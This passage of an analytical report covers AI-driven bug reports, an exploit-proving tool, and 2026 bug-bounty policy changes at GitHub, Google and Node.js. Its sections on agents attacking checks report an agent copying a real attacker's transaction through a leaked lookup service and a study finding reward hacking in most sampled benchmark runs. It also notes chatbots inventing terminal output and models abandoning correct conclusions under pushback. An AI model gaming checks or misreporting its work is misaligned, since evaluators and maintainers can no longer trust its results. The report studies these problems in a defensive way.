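An attempt to prove a finding can also fail when the bug is real. A model may refuse to write an attack, so Antiproof can switch between models from different companies. A bug may be harmless alone but dangerous in combination with others. Cloudflare found that Mythos could combine several low-severity bugs into one serious attack, while other models had often found the same bugs but stopped there. Under Cloudflare's rule, those bugs counted as speculation until a better model combined them.

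A strict demand for proof would also exclude a lot of published vulnerabilities. *Ulysses* (2026), which describes a later system for proving flaws in web applications, estimates that about half of the security advisories in a sample had no proof of exploitability. Some of those flaws may well be unexploitable, but the lack of a proof doesn't show which ones. It seems best to send rejected findings to the ordinary bug queue and try again to prove the more worrying ones when better models appear.

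Proving that an attack is impossible requires a different method, formal verification, which uses mathematics to show that a program has a stated property for every possible input. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries this way. Such a proof is much stronger evidence than a failed attack, but it covers only the property that somebody thought to state.

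### Harms without a simple oracle

Antiproof doesn't yet handle cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as code in another visitor's browser. Cross-site scripting is among the ten most exploited types of weakness in a 2025 list. Handling it is difficult because the evidence would come from a browser, which the prover might control.

Logic bugs are a bigger gap. They break a rule about how the software should work, often without causing a crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that these rules are often implicit and that breaking them rarely causes the failures automated tools look for.

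An obvious way to confirm an exploit against a program that holds cryptocurrency is to check whether the attacker ends up with more money. But *SmartPoC* (2025) points out that this check misses an attacker who has gained an administrator's powers and hasn't yet stolen anything. It cites an estimate that about 80% of real vulnerabilities in such programs are logic flaws.

Writing down the rule is often the hard part. Once labelserver's owner has written that only the customer who ordered a badge may see it, the oracle with the secret badge takes a few minutes to build. An agent could propose such rules from the documentation, but it might invent one that the project never promised to keep. Every accepted attack on that rule would then be a false report, even though its proof runs successfully.

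### Who chooses the configuration

Antiproof checks that the installation has the version, settings and deployment options that the candidate requires. Without this check, the proof of a real flaw could fail because the affected feature was off. But the check also lets the candidate's report largely determine the conditions of its own test.

For example, labelserver might have a debugging option that lets visitors view files, and its manual might warn against using the option on a public server. If a scanner reported that visitors can read files when the option is on, the setup agent would turn it on, the prover would return the secret, and the oracle would accept the proof. The proof would be genuine, but owners who follow the manual's warning would not be at risk.

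The agent that checks each installation is supposed to consider whether it is realistic, and would ideally reject this one. But that requires a language model to judge how people use software, which is the kind of judgement the oracle was meant to avoid. The agent also checks that an attacker with "the reported privileges" can reach the flaw, but those privileges come from the report too.

All three SGLang findings affect only servers with particular optional features or settings. One needs a feature that SGLang's own documentation recommends for two popular models. Another needs the server to accept connections from other machines, which is off by default but necessary for serving remote users. These look like fair choices, because many people have a reason to make them.

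A stricter procedure would choose the configurations before the search starts. For example, Antiproof could test every candidate on the default installation and on the setups the project's manual recommends, then state which of them each proof needs. Findings that work only in a specially built installation could go in a separate list. This would miss flaws in unusual setups that some people use, but maintainers could see which setups each finding applies to.

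Shakevsky and colleagues accept that some of Antiproof's findings may fall outside a project's threat model. They rank findings using a threat model that a language model writes from the project's documentation. They also note that maintainers are sometimes wrong, and that attackers have used flaws developers had dismissed.

### When agents attack the check

In the first run of the a16z experiment, the agent produced profitable attacks in 10 of the 20 cases. a16z crypto's *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?* explains that the researchers had given the agent a service for looking up source code, which could also show later transactions. The agent used it to find the original attacker's transaction and copied the method. After the researchers closed this gap, the agent produced profitable attacks in only two cases.

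The oracle there was right about the flaws, since the attacks did make money. A maintainer could have used those ten proofs, but they were useless for measuring whether the agent could work out an attack for itself. Antiproof's instructions forbid the prover from searching the web, guessing passwords or changing the source code, but instructions are weaker protection than technically blocking those actions.

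In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (September 2026) studied how often agents get around such checks. Human reviewers found reward hacking, including failed attempts, in 314 of 456 agent runs (69%). That rate applies only to a selected sample. The runs came from more than 31,000 public ones on three general benchmarks, none of them about finding vulnerabilities. The study kept only runs with complete records and included some in which people had deliberately got the agent to cheat. If none of the other runs contained cheating, the rate in the whole collection would be about 1%, so the true rate could be almost anything above that.

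The study found that running the scoring program in a separate environment would have removed most of the opportunities to read hidden answers or tamper with the score. Antiproof does this, and its secrets make forgery even harder. But no form of isolation helped when the scoring program treated an error as a success, or when it accepted work that didn't achieve the task's purpose. The oracle that accepts any outage has the second problem, and a prover can exploit it without breaking any rules.

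Shakevsky and colleagues don't report how often their provers tried to fool an oracle. A simple way to find out would be to run each accepted attack, and then a fresh prover, against a copy of the software in which the developers have fixed the flaw. If the oracle still accepts an attack, either the oracle can be fooled or the software has another vulnerability. This test would be especially important before using the oracles to train an agent.

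## GitHub, Google and Node.js: what bug reporters must now prove

Antiproof attacks a copy of the software before anyone sends a report. Projects that accept public reports can't rely on senders to do the same, and several changed their rules in 2026. Some now ask for more proof, and others turn away people without a good record.

### GitHub wants to see the harm

GitHub pays for reports of flaws in its own service, which hosts over 600 million code repositories. In May 2026, GitHub's *Raising the bar* set a stricter standard that requires each report to include a working proof of concept demonstrating real harm, such as crossing a boundary that should have kept the attacker out. GitHub considers a report incomplete if it says a flaw "could lead to" something but doesn't show it. GitHub doesn't object to AI as long as the reporter checks its output.

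In CyberScoop's *AI might cut false positives, but it won’t stop the slop*, Cloudflare's chief security officer, Grant Bourzikas, says speculation is reasonable in a tool for exploring code but "ruinous" in a queue of reports, because dismissing each guess takes someone's time.

Requiring a working proof suits a web service like GitHub better than it would suit a library like libcurl. Reporters have to attack the same GitHub that everyone else uses, so they don't need a test harness, which could contain mistakes, and they have little opportunity to choose unusual settings. A proof that works there shows that the bug is real and reachable. GitHub's staff still have to run the proof themselves, because a chatbot can invent terminal output, as one probably did for evilginx.

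A working proof can still demonstrate something harmless, so GitHub publishes a list of findings it won't accept, such as missing security headers with no demonstrated attack, or ways to discover which usernames exist. It closes such reports as "Not Applicable", which can lower the reporter's Signal, a HackerOne score for the quality of past reports. At curl, a rejected reporter could open a new account the next day, but a low Signal matters to reporters who want to keep their existing account.

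GitHub also rejects most reports of attacks in which the victim chooses to trust the attacker's material. For example, if a user downloads a malicious repository and its scripts run, GitHub considers the download an act of trust. This rule excludes many pointless reports, because the software is meant to run the repository's scripts.

The same reasoning is less convincing for AI assistants. GitHub's examples include prompt injection, where someone hides instructions for an AI model in text that a user asks it to read. People often give text to an assistant because they haven't read it themselves, so it is odd to say that they decided to trust it. GitHub still wants reports of attacks that bypass one of its security controls without requiring the user to trust anything. But a prompt injection that does real damage might not meet that condition, and its finder would earn nothing.

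GitHub now gives branded merchandise instead of a bounty for findings that have no significant security impact but lead it to change its code or documentation. This removes most of the reason to send such findings in bulk, and GitHub still thanks people who report a small problem in good faith.

These requirements make reporting harder, even for good researchers. A skilled researcher may recognise a dangerous flaw long before finding a safe way to demonstrate it on a live service that holds other people's data. The tests of exploit-writing agents also showed that, for many real flaws, the first few attempts at exploitation fail. GitHub's rule will therefore keep out reports of some real vulnerabilities, at least until someone builds a better attack.

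### Judging reporters by their record

GitHub made a second round of changes for reports sent from 27 July 2026. According to GitHub's *Next chapter*, people now need a minimum Signal to use the public programme freely, and those below it can make up to four initial submissions. The company also created an invitation-only programme with faster answers and higher pay:

| Severity | Public programme | Invitation-only programme |
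|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

Researchers qualify for higher pay with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. GitHub says it aims to reward better submissions rather than more of them, but the seven-low route still rewards volume. Seven low findings earn $1,750 at the public rate, and each later one can earn four times as much. The May rule limits this because a finding must have significant impact to earn any money.

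Node.js had already made a similar change. Its *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* says the project received over 30 reports between 15 December and 15 January, more than its team could handle. The project began to require a HackerOne Signal score of 1.0, at first with an exception for newcomers. On 19 February it stopped accepting HackerOne reports from newcomers without a score and told them to contact the team on Slack instead.

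A minimum score filters reports by the sender's record rather than by whether the finding is real, so a false report from someone with a good record still gets through. The user who sent curl the invented WebSocket overflow in 2023 had a decent record on HackerOne, so a minimum score might not have stopped that report. The rule should work best against people who send many bad reports, because their scores fall.

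The rule is hardest on newcomers, who may have found something serious on their first attempt. GitHub's four trial submissions are a reasonable compromise, though a spammer could open several accounts and get four with each. Node.js has closed that loophole on HackerOne. Asking newcomers to make contact on Slack takes more effort from them and the team, but it makes it harder to send a chatbot's answer to many projects quickly.

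### How Matteo Collina rejects a report

In *Triaging the AI Horde* (Adventures in Nodeland, August 2026), Node.js maintainer Matteo Collina writes that he gets 20 to 40 reports a week, nearly all written by AI, and that three to five duplicates usually come with them. He also maintains other JavaScript software and doesn't say how many of the reports concern Node.js, so we can't conclude from his figures that the project's volume has risen several times over since January. But requiring a minimum score has clearly not stopped AI-written reports from reaching him.

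Collina's clearest test is whether the reported behaviour falls within the threat model. He says a cursory reading of the threat model would often show that it doesn't, so most of his triage is explaining this to an AI. The test rules out non-exploitable findings, such as labelserver's crash on a long configuration line. Somebody would still have to read or run the code to reject an invented crash that supposedly crosses a real security boundary.

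For the rest, he works with an AI agent on a virtual machine. The agent receives the report from HackerOne, and he repeatedly challenges its conclusions. This usually ends with a long explanation of why the report is wrong, written for the reporter's AI. Less often, the agent convinces him that the vulnerability is real.

Collina says his threshold for accepting reports is much higher than it used to be because he accepted some in the past that he should have rejected. But repeatedly challenging an agent is a doubtful way to find out whether a flaw is real. Language models tend to give in when a user keeps disagreeing, so the agent may abandon a correct conclusion. He could measure this by putting old, confirmed Node.js vulnerabilities through the same process and counting how many are wrongly rejected.

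He also pays much more attention once he realises that he is dealing with a person. A researcher who uses AI to write clear English, perhaps because it is their second language, may therefore get less attention than their finding deserves.

### Google's rules, then its pause

Google has paid for reports of flaws in its open-source software since August 2022, when it launched the Open Source Software Vulnerability Rewards Program. The programme separates product vulnerabilities, which are flaws in the software itself, from supply-chain reports, which describe ways to tamper with code or packages before users receive them.

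Google's rules already excluded many worthless findings before this year's changes. Google generally paid nothing for flaws with negligible impact, or for harm caused by someone else's program misusing its code. It also asked for a buildable proof of concept and a description of the attack. It still received worthless reports, and although it doesn't pay for excluded findings, someone has to read each report to tell whether an exclusion applies.

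One of those rules may even have encouraged unfinished reports. Google judged each flaw by the most dangerous attack its reward panel could think of, even if the reporter had not thought of it. This helped people who found a serious bug without realizing how serious it was, but it also let reporters submit a crash and leave the analysis to Google. GitHub now requires reporters to do that analysis themselves.

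In March 2026 Google said AI-generated reports had surged. According to Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, some reports gave made-up ways to trigger a flaw. Others identified real coding mistakes, such as buffer overflows, but the code was unreachable or the mistake hardly mattered. Google stopped paying for certain lower-tier vulnerabilities and asked for stronger proof of others, such as reproduction through OSS-Fuzz, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). That headline goes too far, since in the quoted statements Google asks for better evidence and doesn't forbid AI.

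Google's requirement that reporters reproduce a crash in OSS-Fuzz stops reports with invented triggers. It does much less to stop reports of unreachable bugs, because the harness may cause the crash. The requirement would be stricter if Google accepted only crashes from harnesses that the project's developers had written before the report arrived.

Google has moved away from long explanations in Android and Chrome bug reports. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* quotes Google's view that the best reports contain "only a reproducer and the necessary artifacts". This makes sense where Google's engineers know the product well enough to judge the harm faster than they could read an AI's account of it.

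On 1 October Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its open-source bug bounty programme. It attributed the decision to a significant rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*. Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 but did not promise to reopen the programme then. It still accepts supply-chain reports, and reports already in the queue are unaffected.

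The pause applies to real findings as well as worthless ones. Under the old rules, a researcher who found a serious flaw in one of Google's most sensitive projects could have earned up to $7,500. Poireault (2026) writes in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* that Google now directs people to its other reward programmes, or to one that pays for security patches. Someone whose finding fits none of these can still report it, but probably won't be paid.

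### The same five findings under three tests

The differences are easier to see with labelserver. Each column below applies one test alone, although the projects combine several.

| Finding | Working proof of harm | Crash in a generated harness | Reading the threat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| False: a long name sent to handle_name overruns the buffer | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts, because the claimed attack is in scope |
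| Unreachable: draw_text overruns when called directly | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts, unless the reader traces the callers |
| Non-exploitable: a long configuration line crashes the server | Rejects, if the reader asks what the attacker gained | Accepts | Rejects |
| Trivial: a badge's width leaks under two odd settings | Depends on how much harm counts | Probably rejects | Accepts |
| Real: a visitor can read other customers' badges | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |

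The harness test is the worst of the three here because it accepts two worthless findings and rejects the only real vulnerability. It would work better for a project whose dangerous flaws are mostly memory errors.

### What a $315 scan costs to read

In his October 2026 slides, Stenberg quotes an example of how much cheaper it has become to produce findings than to check them. The figures come from *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* by Contrast Security, a vendor that promotes watching applications while they run, so it benefits if scanning source code looks expensive.

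Contrast had Claude Sonnet 4.6 scan a business application of 1.8 million lines. The scan cost $315 in model fees and returned 3,560 findings, 1,000 of them rated high severity. Contrast then assumed that an engineer costing $72 an hour would need 30 minutes for each:

```
3,560 findings × 0.5 hours × $72 = $128,160
```

This is a projection, not a bill that anyone paid. It depends entirely on the time per finding:

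| Time per finding | Hours of work | Labour cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 297 | $21,000 |
| 30 minutes (Contrast's assumption) | 1,780 | $128,000 |
| 3 hours | 10,680 | $769,000 |
| 8 hours | 28,480 | $2.1 million |

Stenberg's estimate of hours to days per issue would put the cost in the lower half of the table, but it applies to polished reports sent to curl. Many findings in a raw scan take far less time to dismiss. One of Contrast's examples is a "critical" warning that an attacker could insert commands into a database query. The program inserts only a fixed name, defined next to the query, so an engineer could reject the warning in a minute or two. An unreachable overflow takes longer because the engineer has to trace its callers. Even at five minutes per finding, the labour would cost 68 times as much as the scan.

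Nobody has to read all 3,560 findings, and Contrast concedes that many aren't worth triaging. Reading only the 1,000 high-severity findings would cost $36,000, and an engineer who read a random 50 for $1,800 might reasonably discard the rest. The cost per real flaw would be a more useful figure, but Contrast doesn't say how many of the findings were real. If someone read them all, each real flaw would cost about $3,600 to find if 1% were real, or $360 if 10% were.

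Using AI to sort the findings still left most of them for people to read. Contrast had a panel of three models vote on 523 findings. The panel confirmed 14.9% and marked 57% as needing more analysis, so it dismissed about 28%. At that rate, people would have to read about 2,560 of the 3,560 findings, at a cost of about $92,000. Engineers checked the panel's results and found that half of the remaining findings were false.

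A more thorough scan, with a separate agent for each type of flaw, produced better findings. Contrast didn't run it on the whole application but estimated that it would cost $43,000 to $107,000 in model fees, or $65,000 to $150,000 with triage included. It concludes that smarter AI only moves the cost around. That is true for a company that pays for both the scan and the triage, but for an open-source project it matters a great deal who pays for each. A stranger who runs the cheap scan spends $315 and leaves the triage to the maintainers, while one who runs the thorough scan pays most of the total. GitHub's demand for a working proof also shifts more of the work to reporters.

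### Duplicates from people running the same tools

None of the tests above would filter out duplicates. A duplicate can describe a serious, reachable vulnerability and include a perfect proof, and be worthless only because someone else has already reported the vulnerability.

In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, wrote that its security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same things with the same tools. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* quotes his advice that anyone who finds a bug with AI should assume somebody else has found it too. He wants reporters to read the documentation and write a patch, so that they add something to what the AI did.

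Contrast's tests seem to suggest the opposite. When it ran three scanners on a smaller program, only three findings, 5% of the total, appeared in all three sets of results. When it ran its simplest scanner three times, only 17% of the findings appeared every time. The first result is doubtful because the scanners returned 63 findings in total, which can't include 59 different ones if three appeared in all three lists. Still, it is plausible that two scans of the same code often produce different findings.

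Both observations can be right when many people scan the same code. Suppose 50 people scan the kernel and each has an independent 5% chance of finding a particular bug. Any particular two of them will rarely both find it, but when one person finds it, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the other 49 has too. Real bugs may also turn up more consistently than false ones, since two of Contrast's scanners found both of its clearest real flaws.

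Torvalds has also argued, in a remark Collina quotes, that bugs found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret". If so, keeping them on a private list protects little, and it stops reporters from seeing that someone has already reported the same bug. Curl similarly made minor reports public in October. The argument is strong for bugs that a cheap scan finds every time. It is weaker for a bug that appears in one scan out of a hundred, because attackers may not have found it yet and a public report would reveal it to them.

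Attaching patches could make duplicate reports more of a burden. TechRadar describes a test by 1Password's research team in which 49.3% of AI-written patches left at least one way to exploit the flaw, so a maintainer who receives five duplicates with five different patches may have to review all five patches.

### More reports, and longer waits for good ones

In *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis*, HackerOne co-founder Alex Rice writes that the platform received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier. About 25% were valid in both periods. Rice, whose company sells help with triage, takes the steady rate as good news about quality.

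Although the share of valid reports held steady, people still had far more bad reports to read. The figures imply that valid reports rose from about 6,700 to 11,700 a month, while the rest rose from about 20,000 to 35,200. The share also varied widely between projects. Curl's confirmed rate fell sharply in 2025 and then recovered, while the rate across the platform hardly changed.

Fixes have not kept up even with the valid reports. Rice says HackerOne's customers fixed only about 19% more vulnerabilities than a year earlier. HackerOne (2026) reports that the number of valid reports still open rose 131% between 2024 and 2026. The average time to resolve a report fell from 135 days to 62 over the same two years, but such averages usually exclude reports that are still open.

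HackerOne also surveyed 111 security leaders at large companies, who said validating a critical finding takes an average of 30 hours. Contrast's half-hour figure isn't directly comparable, because the survey covers only critical findings and the 30 hours may include time a report spends waiting. Still, half an hour looks optimistic for any finding that isn't dismissed on first reading.

This also hurts skilled researchers. Shubham Shah, a well-known security researcher quoted by Help Net Security, says organisations now take far longer to review legitimate reports. He can't see himself continuing to send his best research to some programmes he has contributed to for a decade, because they treat him like someone with no credibility. GitHub's invitation-only programme should help people like him, but it may do little for talented newcomers, whose reports still have to wait in the public queue.

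The delay can also affect ordinary users. Keverenge reports that GrapheneOS, a project that makes a security-focused version of Android, says Google is "completely overwhelmed" by flaws that AI has found inside and outside the company, and that the volume is affecting how Android's security fixes are handled. Google's explanation of its pause concerns invalid reports, so if GrapheneOS is right, valid reports are a separate problem.

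### Why Google and curl describe different floods

In April 2026 Stenberg said that curl's slop problem was over, and he reported in his October slides that the slop rate had stayed low. Five days before he presented those slides, Google stopped accepting reports because most of the automated ones were invalid. Both accounts may be true, though they seem to conflict.

The simplest explanation is that Stenberg and Google are counting different things. Stenberg was writing about fabricated or empty reports, and Google about all the reports it considers invalid. Curl's confirmed rate in April was 15 to 16%, so about 85% of its reports were not vulnerabilities. Stenberg could truthfully have said that the vast majority weren't valid in the same month that he announced the end of slop. His slides chart slop, ordinary bugs and confirmed vulnerabilities separately, whereas Google published only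 a single phrase.

Some of the confusion comes from the press. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) and TechRadar both use the term "AI slop", but Google's announcement doesn't. Google complained of invented triggers in March, the month Stenberg says curl's reports improved, but its October announcement doesn't mention them. Fabricated reports may have become rare at Google too, leaving mostly unreachable and minor findings.

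If Google does receive more fabrication than curl, one reason may be that Google paid for product vulnerabilities until October, while curl has paid nothing since February. But a project that pays nothing can still receive many reports. Node.js lost the funding for its rewards in the spring, when the Internet Bug Bounty stopped taking submissions, and Collina was still describing a horde of AI-written reports in August. He doesn't say how many were fabricated, so his account can't show whether ending the rewards affected fabrication.

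Google's programme may also attract more reporters who aim for volume than curl's does. It covered the public repositories of every Google-owned organisation on GitHub, which gives someone with an automated scanner a huge number of targets and a single place to send the results. Much of that code gets little use, so it probably contains many real bugs that harm nobody. Curl, by contrast, is one heavily tested program, and its team publishes the reports it rejects.

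No source has tested any of these explanations. Google could largely settle which is right by publishing how many of the reports it rejected before and after March were fabricated, unreachable, minor or duplicates. If it reopens the programme in 2027 with the old rewards and stricter proof requirements, a fall in fabricated reports would also suggest that the rewards were not the main cause.
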